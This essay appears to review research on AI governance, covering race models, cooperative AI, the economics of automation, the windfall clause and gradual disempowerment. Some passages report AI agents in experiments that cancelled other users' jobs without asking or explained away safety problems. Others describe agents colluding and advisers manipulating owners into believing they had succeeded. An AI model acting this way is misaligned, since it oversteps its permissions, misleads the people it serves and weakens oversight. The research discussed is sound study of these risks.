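In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all at OpenAI at the time, asked why AI companies might take less care than companies in other industries. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but regulation, liability and customers' demands make it expensive for them to sell something unsafe. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge an AI system's safety as easily as a car's, regulators may not understand the system either, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

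Companies may therefore cut safety to gain speed until all of them are worse off than if they had agreed not to, as the two rivals in the 2013 model are. Askell and her co-authors named five conditions that make an agreement more likely to hold:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates doesn't lose much if others cheat.
- A cheat doesn't gain much.
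- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

They then proposed practical steps, including joint safety research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting ethical and safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development. A company that believes its rivals are reckless has less reason to be careful itself, even if it is wrong.

They acknowledged how much depends on their assumptions. Being first is not always an advantage, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes. If it is no advantage in AI, there is less reason to race. They also doubted that the race must end, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as carmakers do. In that kind of race, a company with a large lead has less need to trade safety for speed.

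### Attack, defence and nuclear weapons

Researchers who study the offence-defence balance ask whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders, and so gives states more reason to strike first. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their model, added investment helps the attacker up to a point and the defender after that. Stafford and colleagues credit them with reconciling the view that cyber conflict favours attackers with the view that it favours defenders.

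Dafoe returned to the subject at least twice more. With Toby Shevlane, he asked whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it. According to GovAI, they argued that publishing software flaws often helps defenders but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. That paper is about misuse, but a 2021 paper by Daniel Bressler, Trager and Dafoe is closer to structural risk because it considers how the balance between offense and defense affects the costs of living in a world without a central authority. Its subtitle refers to cases in which people are better off when attackers have the advantage.

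Nuclear deterrence was the most detailed example in the article that introduced structural risk. Dafoe also included it in an early set of slides, along with automated systems that could escalate a conflict or retaliate on their own. In January 2020, GovAI hosted a workshop on AI and international stability with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But none of the main publications GovAI listed for 2020 or 2021 is primarily about AI and nuclear deterrence.

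Analysts at defence research organisations filled some of this gap. In a 2018 RAND report that the Stafford paper quotes, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that the most dangerous time comes just after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking missile launchers. Errors and misunderstandings are likely during this "break-in period" and become rarer with experience. The option to wait in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model captures much the same idea. Other analysts have warned of "flash wars", in which two automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes.

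GovAI did study how governments once tried to stop a nuclear race. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe examined the debates of 1944 to 1951 over the Baruch Plan. In the summary GovAI published, they conclude that a technology that threatens everyone's existence can win broad support for radical schemes of international control, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical". This is a useful warning to anyone who expects a frightening AI system to bring governments together, but it comes from a single case, in which one state already had the weapon.

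### Where the two fields met

Many of these problems come down to cooperation, and in 2020 technical and governance researchers proposed to study it together. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, were eight researchers, nearly all from the AI company DeepMind apart from Dafoe. They grouped the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings:

- **Understanding** what others believe, want and can do.
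- **Communication**, including with those who have a reason to deceive.
- **Commitment**, so that others can rely on a promise.
- **Institutions**, such as norms, laws and reputation systems.

Dafoe and colleagues gave the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another driver will make room only if sure that the car won't stop in the gap. States that want to share vaccines in a pandemic face a similar problem, because each may break its promise when a crisis comes. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that cooperation can do harm, because a group that cooperates well can exclude outsiders, and the ability to make credible promises also lets an agent make credible threats.

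The agenda soon attracted funding. In May 2021 a Swiss non-profit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million to a new Cooperative AI Foundation. The prospective trustees listed on an archived copy of the foundation's website came from both fields, which was the kind of crossover Critch had wanted. They included Dafoe, Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who was then setting up Anthropic.

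*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the foundation's first technical report, has 44 authors, including Alan Chan of GovAI and researchers from DeepMind and Anthropic. It sorts failures by the AI agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may end up in conflict. Agents may also collude in markets, where people want them to compete.

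To illustrate the simplest failure, they trained one language model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. Each model followed good rules, but one pulled right for an ambulance and the other pulled left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Hammond and colleagues state that aligning each agent with its user won't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They also describe multi-agent risks as "systematically underappreciated and understudied". There was much earlier work on races, but most of it is about companies and states that build AI, whereas theirs is about AI systems that act for people. They say these risks were neglected because few such systems were in use and researchers had not yet solved the problems of a single agent.

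Funders have since tried to fill this gap. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences offered researchers up to $10 million, according to the foundation's announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The call itself, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is for technical work on topics such as realistic test environments, ways to verify an agent's identity, and tools for detecting collusion.

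### Experiments with groups of agents

By 2026 researchers could test some of these ideas on capable models. The experiment closest to structural risk is *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). The researchers had 50 AI agents choose between two roads and added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip. The agents reasoned alike and crowded onto one road, leaving the other almost empty, and the average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

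Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but one switch would hardly have helped the other drivers. The harm came from many similar systems reacting the same way to the same message, so it fits Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 agents together with 5 people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

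Another experiment points to the same cause. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options to complete eight jobs. For two of the models, giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average to 7.25 jobs, from between 5 and 6 when all nine had the same number. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever its number was. Agents using the two models that improved chose each option about as often overall as before, so the gain came from their choices being less uniform within each group.

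Agents that serve different users can also perform worse than a single agent shared by all of them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave researchers' agents a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single agent that served everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, separate agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent, and separate agents that could not achieved 7 per cent. Some models' agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Adding a team leader improved performance.

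Even agents that share a goal can neglect safety. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With the most capable model tested, the share of cases the team's software detected was 59 percentage points lower than for software built by one agent. Team members kept to their own tasks and often ignored or explained away problems elsewhere. Adding both a named safety lead and a written safety specification largely fixed this.

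In the last two experiments, the remedy was to make someone responsible for the whole group. A company can appoint a person or an agent to do this for its own systems, but rival states can't appoint anyone to be responsible for all of them, so the older work on treaties and commitments still matters.

### A danger to reduce or a contest to win?

Researchers studying rivalry between the United States and China can treat the race itself as the danger or ask how one side should stay ahead. GovAI's researchers mostly did not take sides. In two of the publications GovAI listed for 2020 and 2021, the study of the Baruch Plan and Ding and Dafoe's paper on strategic assets, they looked for ways to restrain rivalry. Two of Ding's other papers explain how general-purpose technologies change military power and let one country overtake another. The clearest exception is his essay on China's role in setting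 technical standards, which, according to GovAI, "highlights areas where the U.S. can preserve its interests in cyberspace".

The balance is different among GovAI's affiliates in Washington. The CSET papers that GovAI listed for 2020 include one on American strengths in the chip workforce and another on which countries have a data advantage in military AI. These start from a country's position in the race, though they are only a few titles.

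More recently, security specialists have studied the race as a danger in its own right. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts in AI and international relations on how a race between the two countries could cause instability. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

The two approaches are sometimes compatible. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a wider American lead could make the world safer if it left China too far behind to bother racing. A slightly smaller lead could leave China desperate and still capable enough to take risks with safety. Recommending export controls or more chip engineers for the sake of safety therefore requires knowing how far behind China is and how bad it would consider losing, and the race models don't estimate either.

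## Who studied automation's effect on wages, jobs and ownership?

Economists did most of the research on how automation affects pay and ownership, while governance researchers modelled races. Economists were writing about the subject long before anyone founded an AI governance centre. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes worried about how people would live once technology gave them too much leisure. Researchers connected with GovAI later studied an extreme case that earlier models had not focused on, in which machines can do nearly everything people are paid to do.

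### Compensating the losers

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, took up Keynes's essay and suggested that a few innovators might face the problem of too much leisure while most workers earned far less than they used to. Their paper came out eight months before Dafoe's agenda, and Anton Korinek later joined GovAI as an affiliate.

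They described two ways innovation increases inequality. Innovators usually earn more than their inventions cost them, and governments can reduce this surplus through competition policy and changes to patent law. Innovation also changes the demand for different kinds of labour and capital, so a new machine can lower the wages of people who have never dealt with its inventor. Taxes and transfers can offset these losses.

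Korinek and Stiglitz defended such transfers as a substitute for insurance. If people could insure themselves against automation before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, their insurance would require the winners to compensate the losers. Nobody can buy this insurance, partly because someone would have had to write the contract before anyone had thought of AI. A government that taxes the winners and pays the losers is therefore doing roughly what a perfect insurance market would have done. Korinek and Stiglitz also doubted that such taxes would deter many inventors. They saw little reason to think that Bill Gates would have innovated much less if he had known in advance that he would lose half of everything he made above $10 billion.

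Korinek and Stiglitz then modelled a machine that can replace a worker completely. In the short run, each extra machine shifts income from workers to the owners of other capital. In the long run, people can build as many of these machines as they like, so growth depends on a resource nobody can make more of, and its owners receive all the gains. A government can tax those owners without reducing production, because the resource's supply is fixed, and use the money to make everybody better off. But if redistribution is too costly, some workers will lose, and Korinek and Stiglitz thought it would be rational for those workers to oppose the technology.

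In *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), Klinova and Korinek asked what AI developers could do before jobs are lost. They noted that people treat an unfair or opaque AI system as unacceptable but often accept the loss of millions of jobs as inevitable, which leaves workers to retrain and taxpayers to support them. They wanted developers to share the responsibility, and gave them a list of questions about each product: whom it will displace and where, whom it will create work for, and whether it will make goods cheap enough for sales to grow.

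A customer service chatbot, for example, displaces staff in the United States, India and the Philippines. It also creates jobs for software engineers and salespeople, but probably fewer of them, in different places and for people with more education. Even a tool meant to help workers can cost jobs. If it raises each worker's output by 10 per cent and the company can't sell more, the company needs about a tenth fewer workers. If the company cuts its price and customers buy much more, it may hire more workers.

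### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), six researchers at GovAI proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could have produced them. This would share the gains without depending on new taxes. The money could support people who had lost their jobs and reduce inequality between shareholders and everyone else.

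The proposed rates work like income tax bands, except that they depend on the company's profits as a share of the world's output.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

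A company that signed in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of such success would have faced an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Because the expected cost is so low, O'Keefe and colleagues thought American company law would allow directors to sign, much as it lets them grant share options that may later be worth billions.

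O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall. But a clause can send money abroad and needs only one company's agreement, whereas a large tax reform needs a political majority. *Democratising AI* (2023) also presents the clause as a middle way, because charity is unreliable and taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories monopolise the profits. The clause is weaker on enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about accounting tricks and deliberate evasion, and conceded that the clause alone probably couldn't stop a company determined to break its promise. A company earning nearly 2 per cent of the world's output, as in their example, would be hard to defeat in court.

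Others studied how the Windfall Clause would affect a race between AI developers. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to a model of this competition. They found that companies gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. The online post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that a version of the clause that departs from ordinary corporate governance could intensify the race.

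The clause would share some of the income from AI, but even if a company kept its promise, its shareholders would still own the machines and decide how to use them.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out how wages would change as machines approached the ability to do every human task. They built on a framework developed by the economists Joseph Zeira, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a collection of tasks. People can do all the tasks, machines can do some, and automation increases the machines' share. The tasks complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, where extra waiters can't make up for a missing cook.

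The result is easiest to see with numbers. The economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, and machines can do a fraction *a* of the tasks. Korinek and Suh measure how easily more of one task can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5, one of the values they use, and overall productivity is 1, then output (Y) and the wage (w) are

Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

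w = (Y × (1 − a) / L)²

The labour share is w × L / Y. These formulas hold as long as labour is scarcer than capital, in the sense shown in the example.

Suppose there are 10 units of capital and 1 of labour. With half the tasks automated, output is 1 / (0.025 + 0.25), or about 3.6. The wage is (3.64 × 0.5)², or 3.3, so workers receive 91 per cent of income. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of automation.

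| Tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, automation helps workers a great deal. Capital is plentiful, and the economy gains by using it for more tasks. People can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, and employers pay well for those tasks because they limit the rest of production.

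But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks. When just under 70 per cent of tasks are automated, the crowding begins to outweigh the gain in productivity, and wages fall. At 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 per cent, each remaining task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, so an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital. The wage stays at 1 from there to full automation, almost four fifths below its peak, even though output has risen by half.

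More capital can delay the fall in wages. If the capital stock doubled to 20 while automation went from 70 to 80 per cent, the wage would rise from 4.7 to 7.7 instead of dropping to 3.7. The labour share would still fall, from 65 to 56 per cent. So workers can become richer while a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.

Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In the version where some tasks always remain for people, the result depends on how fast those tasks disappear. With the settings they use in their simulations, the thresholds are 9 and 18 per cent a year:

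- If the remaining tasks shrink by less than 9 per cent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages keep growing in the long run, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18 per cent, capital can't keep up and wages collapse.

In the paper's formal statement of the middle case, the labour share approaches 100 per cent. This must be a slip, because output grows faster than wages under the paper's own growth rates, so the share approaches zero.

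In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse if machines can eventually do everything, however much people save. When this takes 20 years in their simulations, wages rise slightly before they fall, and when it takes five, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh also simulated a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse in that case too, but recover from around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. In a later paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes from this that wages may fall even if full automation never arrives.

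Some of their extensions make the outlook worse. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital can't grow enough, and wages eventually collapse, even if some tasks always remain for people. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group may earn ever more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine earns its owner.

Automating research has the opposite effect because it raises the productivity of everything, including labour. Korinek and Suh took part of this argument from a proof by Philip Trammell and Korinek, whose 2021 guide to growth under transformative AI covers output, wages and the labour share. In the model, once machines do enough of both production and research, each speeds up the other and output becomes infinite in finite time. Wages also rise, though the labour share still declines. Korinek and Suh expect physical limits to eventually stop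 this growth.

A government could also slow automation. In their simulation, this keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Society might instead reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker.

The model also assumes that a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in the example above, this household is richer than ever, with an income of 11, of which 10 comes from capital. A worker with no capital would have an income of 1. Whether the collapse is a disaster therefore depends on who owns the machines, which the basic model leaves out.

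### What GovAI measured in 2025

GovAI's 2025 economics research was about what existing AI could do for particular firms and workers. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (2025), by Benjamin Labaschin, Sam Manning and colleagues, builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of occupations. In the earlier study, human raters and the language model GPT-4 classed a task as exposed if a language model could plausibly double a worker's productivity at it. Labaschin and his co-authors combined these ratings with data on how many people each firm employs in each occupation.

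In the average American firm in their sample of publicly traded companies, language models alone could do this for 17 per cent of tasks. The figure rises to 47 per cent if tasks that would also need the models to be integrated into other software are given half weight, and to 77 per cent if they are given full weight. Firms with many technology workers were among the most exposed.

These exposure percentages measure what a model could speed up, not how many jobs will be lost. The effect on employment also depends on how much more customers buy, as Klinova and Korinek's example of the 10 per cent improvement shows.

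For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, Manning and their co-authors ran a randomised trial in which advanced law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a tool that bases its answers on legal sources, or with no AI. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by about 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent AI. The gains were especially large for complex tasks such as drafting persuasive letters. The quality of the work also improved, although o1-preview introduced some invented facts. In the law journal version, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) give the range of productivity gains as 50 to 130 per cent.

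The trial is good evidence of what AI did for individuals on set tasks, but it wasn't designed to find out whether law firms would hire fewer graduates, lower their fees or take on more cases. Both tools date from 2024, so lawyers with current models may gain more. But Schwarcz himself wrote in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), an article for Insurance Thought Leadership, that AI had so far changed daily legal practice only modestly. He said that many lawyers still avoided it and that those who used it had to check its output carefully.

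### Were economists already covering the subject?

Economists outside the AI governance centres were already studying much of this, and had better data. Acemoglu and Restrepo explained how technology both removes tasks from workers and creates new ones. Klinova and Korinek relied on such research when they wrote that in the United States the two effects roughly balanced for four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement had since far exceeded the creation of new tasks. David Autor of MIT helped lead a large study of the future of work, which he presented at a GovAI seminar. The study found that the labour-market effects of AI and robotics were taking years to unfold.

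The main disagreement is over whether new work will keep appearing. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Autor stress that innovation has usually produced new tasks for people. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine basic mental functions that people already had. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. If machines can perform each of those functions, new occupations won't protect workers. Past experience can't settle the question, because no earlier technology came close to performing all the basic mental functions.

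By 2026 economists could also observe how people were using AI at work. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* uses a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers reported which of their occupation's main tasks they performed and which of those AI regularly helped with. This measures change better than exposure does, because it records how workers use AI rather than how they could use it.

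The evidence from firms doesn't yet show a general loss of jobs. Employers want less of the work that AI does well, but employees move to other tasks and the firms that adopt AI grow, so the net effect on employment has been small. Among American companies with trackable payments to AI suppliers, the heaviest spenders had about 10 per cent more staff over the two years after adoption, and 12 per cent more in entry-level jobs. Light spenders showed no detectable change. These figures may overstate AI's benefit to employment, because companies that are already expanding can afford more AI, and some of their growth may come at the expense of rivals that then cut jobs.

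Good news about employment is also weak evidence about the long run. In the worked example, the wage more than quadruples before it collapses, so an economist who looked only at the first two thirds of the process would conclude that automation was excellent for workers. The same early data would fit an economy in which wages rise forever. Which outcome occurs depends on how many tasks machines will remain unable to do and how quickly capital grows, and economists can't learn either from a survey of today's workplaces.

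A governance researcher in 2018 could therefore reasonably have left wages and jobs to economists, except for near-complete automation, where Korinek and a few co-authors did much of the work. But most of these papers don't address what happens to people's power once nobody needs their labour, so leaving that question to economists would have been harder to justify. Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that "the political issues involved" are an important and perhaps even more difficult question, but beyond the scope of their paper. Their proof that everyone can gain requires a government willing to tax the winners, and they don't ask why it would remain willing if workers could no longer pressure it by withholding their labour.

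Klinova and Korinek discuss bargaining power, but they mean workers' ability to ask for better conditions in a job they still have. O'Keefe and colleagues come closer to politics when they argue that people who receive windfall payments may be less likely to react in ways that destabilise society. In that argument, popular pressure is a danger to be reduced, but it is also one of the few ways people without capital could insist on being paid. When GovAI advertised for research fellows in 2026, its description of the economics of AI mentioned labour markets, competition and growth, but not political power.

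## Who studied the loss of human political influence that automation could bring?

Economists who modelled automation mostly studied its effects on income. Essayists and technical researchers were the first to ask whether people would keep any say over their governments once nobody needed their work. The fullest treatment, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), came out more than six years after Dafoe's agenda, and none of its six authors listed a post at GovAI or at the similar centres in Oxford, Cambridge and Washington. Governance researchers knew about the problem, however. Ben Garfinkel, who became GovAI's acting director in 2021, published a clear version of the political argument that year, but as a blog post.

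### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a slow catastrophe of this kind in his list of existential risks. He thought evolutionary competition might erode humanity's core values over a long time, and that near-term choices could decide whether it did. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined uploaded human minds running an economy too fast for ordinary people to compete in. Competition fills this economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals.

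Kulveit and colleagues review these works as forerunners of their own and also cite Dafoe. In a 2015 article on technological determinism, he argued that economic and military competition limits what societies can become, even if everyone can ignore it for a while. He had therefore published part of the theory three years before his research agenda.

Christiano applied a similar idea to political institutions in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). In the first part, he argued that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and the goals people really have. For example, a campaign can win Bob's vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society he wants.

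Christiano expected institutions to drift towards measurable goals while keeping their outward form. Police would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and legislators would get better at seeming to solve problems. Investors would still own profitable companies, but if they tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

People would correct these distortions for a while, until the system became too complex to correct without more machines of the same kind. A country that stopped the process would fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really would get richer for some time, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

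One critic asked when the effect should become visible, and why this gap should matter more than others, such as the gap between tasks with plenty of data and tasks with little. Christiano's story also depends on a technical failure. He introduced it as one of the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and he later treated Critch's production web in much the same way. A governance researcher who accepted this view could reasonably conclude that alignment researchers were already working on the solution.

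### Garfinkel's case against lasting democracy

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, made an argument that doesn't require AI to be misaligned. He began with democracy's short history. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until about two centuries ago. Social trends that have lasted a couple of centuries often reverse. Ancient Greek democracy lasted a few centuries, and Europe's witch-hunts grew rapidly in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Some trends last much longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but Garfinkel thought the past rarity of democracy made a major decline more likely than not.

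He then asked why democracy had spread when it did, drawing on a theory by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. They hold that elites resist democracy because it means giving up power and accepting policies that ordinary people want, and that this resistance weakens if elites come to fear those policies less or fear revolt more. In Garfinkel's account, industrialisation had both effects and full automation would reverse them.

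| | Farming society | Industrial society | Fully automated society |
|---|---|---|---|
| What elites own | Land | Factories and other capital | Capital that needs no workers |
| How hard it is to redistribute | Easy, since land can be divided | Hard, since dividing a factory disrupts it and owners can build elsewhere | Easier than in an industrial society |
| What elites gain from educating people | Little | A more productive workforce | Nothing |
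| How people can put pressure on elites | Revolt, though people are scattered | Urban crowds, strikes and refusal to serve in mass armies | Very little, if machines can suppress protest |

In an automated society, most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments. Voters would then have more reason to demand radical redistribution, and elites would have more to lose from letting them vote. Garfinkel described the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation where democracy can flourish. He estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy than today.

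Garfinkel warned that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm and that this one neglects culture. A reader pointed out that he had shown only that some long trends reverse, not how often they do, and suggested an estimate closer to 50 per cent until somebody had checked. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of historical trends, and later said that nobody should take his estimate of four in five too seriously.

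Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, examined the historical part of such an argument by reviewing research on why democracies arose and survived. Von Knebel gave fear of revolt less weight than Garfinkel did and thought it unlikely to be the main cause of modern democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens, for example, are not noticeably more democratic. The evidence for the influence of mass armies was stronger, since European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when they needed people to fight and pay taxes.

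This changes the explanation but leads to much the same forecast, because automated weapons would also make mass armies unnecessary. Von Knebel also considered why democracies last. One study found that income per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic, and democracies have been good at winning wars and processing information. If AI systems do most of the inventing and planning, dictatorships might catch up. But modern democracy is so recent that researchers have few cases to generalise from.

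Garfinkel's essay doesn't seem to have started a research programme at GovAI, whose later lists contain few titles close to the subject. GovAI's 2021 report listed the essay among forum posts, apart from the main publications. Garfinkel's entry among the main publications was a study of cryptography, though it did consider predictions about the technology's long-term political effects.

The essay gave other researchers little to build on. Garfinkel wrote that he wasn't sure what his prediction implied for anyone trying to improve the future. He was also thinking about a timescale of centuries, while GovAI was turning to policy questions about the next few years.

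### Why societies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from democracy to the economy and culture. They start from the claim that large social systems mostly serve people, but not automatically. People control these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

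Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they work. If AI takes over the work, workers no longer receive most of the money, and producers have less reason to make what workers want.

Competition makes this hard to resist, as in Critch's production web. Employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human workers but not for software. Workers who expect machines to take over an occupation may stop training for it, which increases the need for the machines.

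Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities.

In the argument about culture, beliefs and practices compete to spread. In the past, a belief that ruined its holders tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful an ideology could be. If AI systems can create and spread culture among themselves, an ideology could outlast its human followers.

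Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. A short prompt can now bring it out in other companies' models. The harm has been small, but the case shows that a cultural pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily.

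States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who write and apply the law. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and give them a voice, because it needs them to be productive and cooperative. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits, it would lose much of that reason. Automating the police and army could also remove the possibility that they refuse to fire on a crowd. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

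Kulveit and colleagues support the tax example with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes doesn't necessarily stop representing them. Rich democracies would likewise enter an automated economy with their institutions already in place. However, Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, which a fully automated state would not.

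The last part of the argument is that one system may fail to protect people from the others. If wages fall, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money just when it had stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic remedy relies on a government that faces pressures of its own. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby the government and shape public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

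If the three systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, perhaps not even enough to survive. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh had described a related danger in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. In gradual disempowerment, people could lose control of their society without any such trigger, even as it became steadily richer and more orderly.

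### Who wrote it

The six co-authors came from universities and smaller organisations. Jan Kulveit was at Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas at Telic Research, Nora Ammann at the British agency ARIA, and Deger Turan at the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus. David Krueger was a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, and Duvenaud was one in Toronto. Krueger had written ARCHES with Critch, so the thesis partly continued work that technical researchers had begun in 2020.

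Kulveit and colleagues believed others had neglected the subject. They wrote that misuse and sudden takeovers by misaligned systems "have motivated most of the work on AI existential risk", in both governance and technical research. Their examples of governance research were *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* and a paper on safety cases, which both belong to the work on frontier AI that GovAI was doing.

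GovAI's lists of main publications fit Kulveit and colleagues' description of the topic as neglected, although that description was not based on a count of papers, and researchers tend to present a new topic as neglected when they introduce it. The two groups had some contact, since Kulveit and colleagues thanked Marie Buhl, the lead author of the safety-case paper, for her help.

### Would ownership or honest advisers protect people?

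*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people can lose their wages without losing their income. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income they produce goes to the humans who own them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, the critic argues, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Competition doesn't force anyone to let AI systems own property either, because an owner can let them run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

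Defenders of the thesis doubt that ownership would last. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points to the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. In a fast-changing economy, owners may also struggle to buy a share of everything that is about to become valuable.

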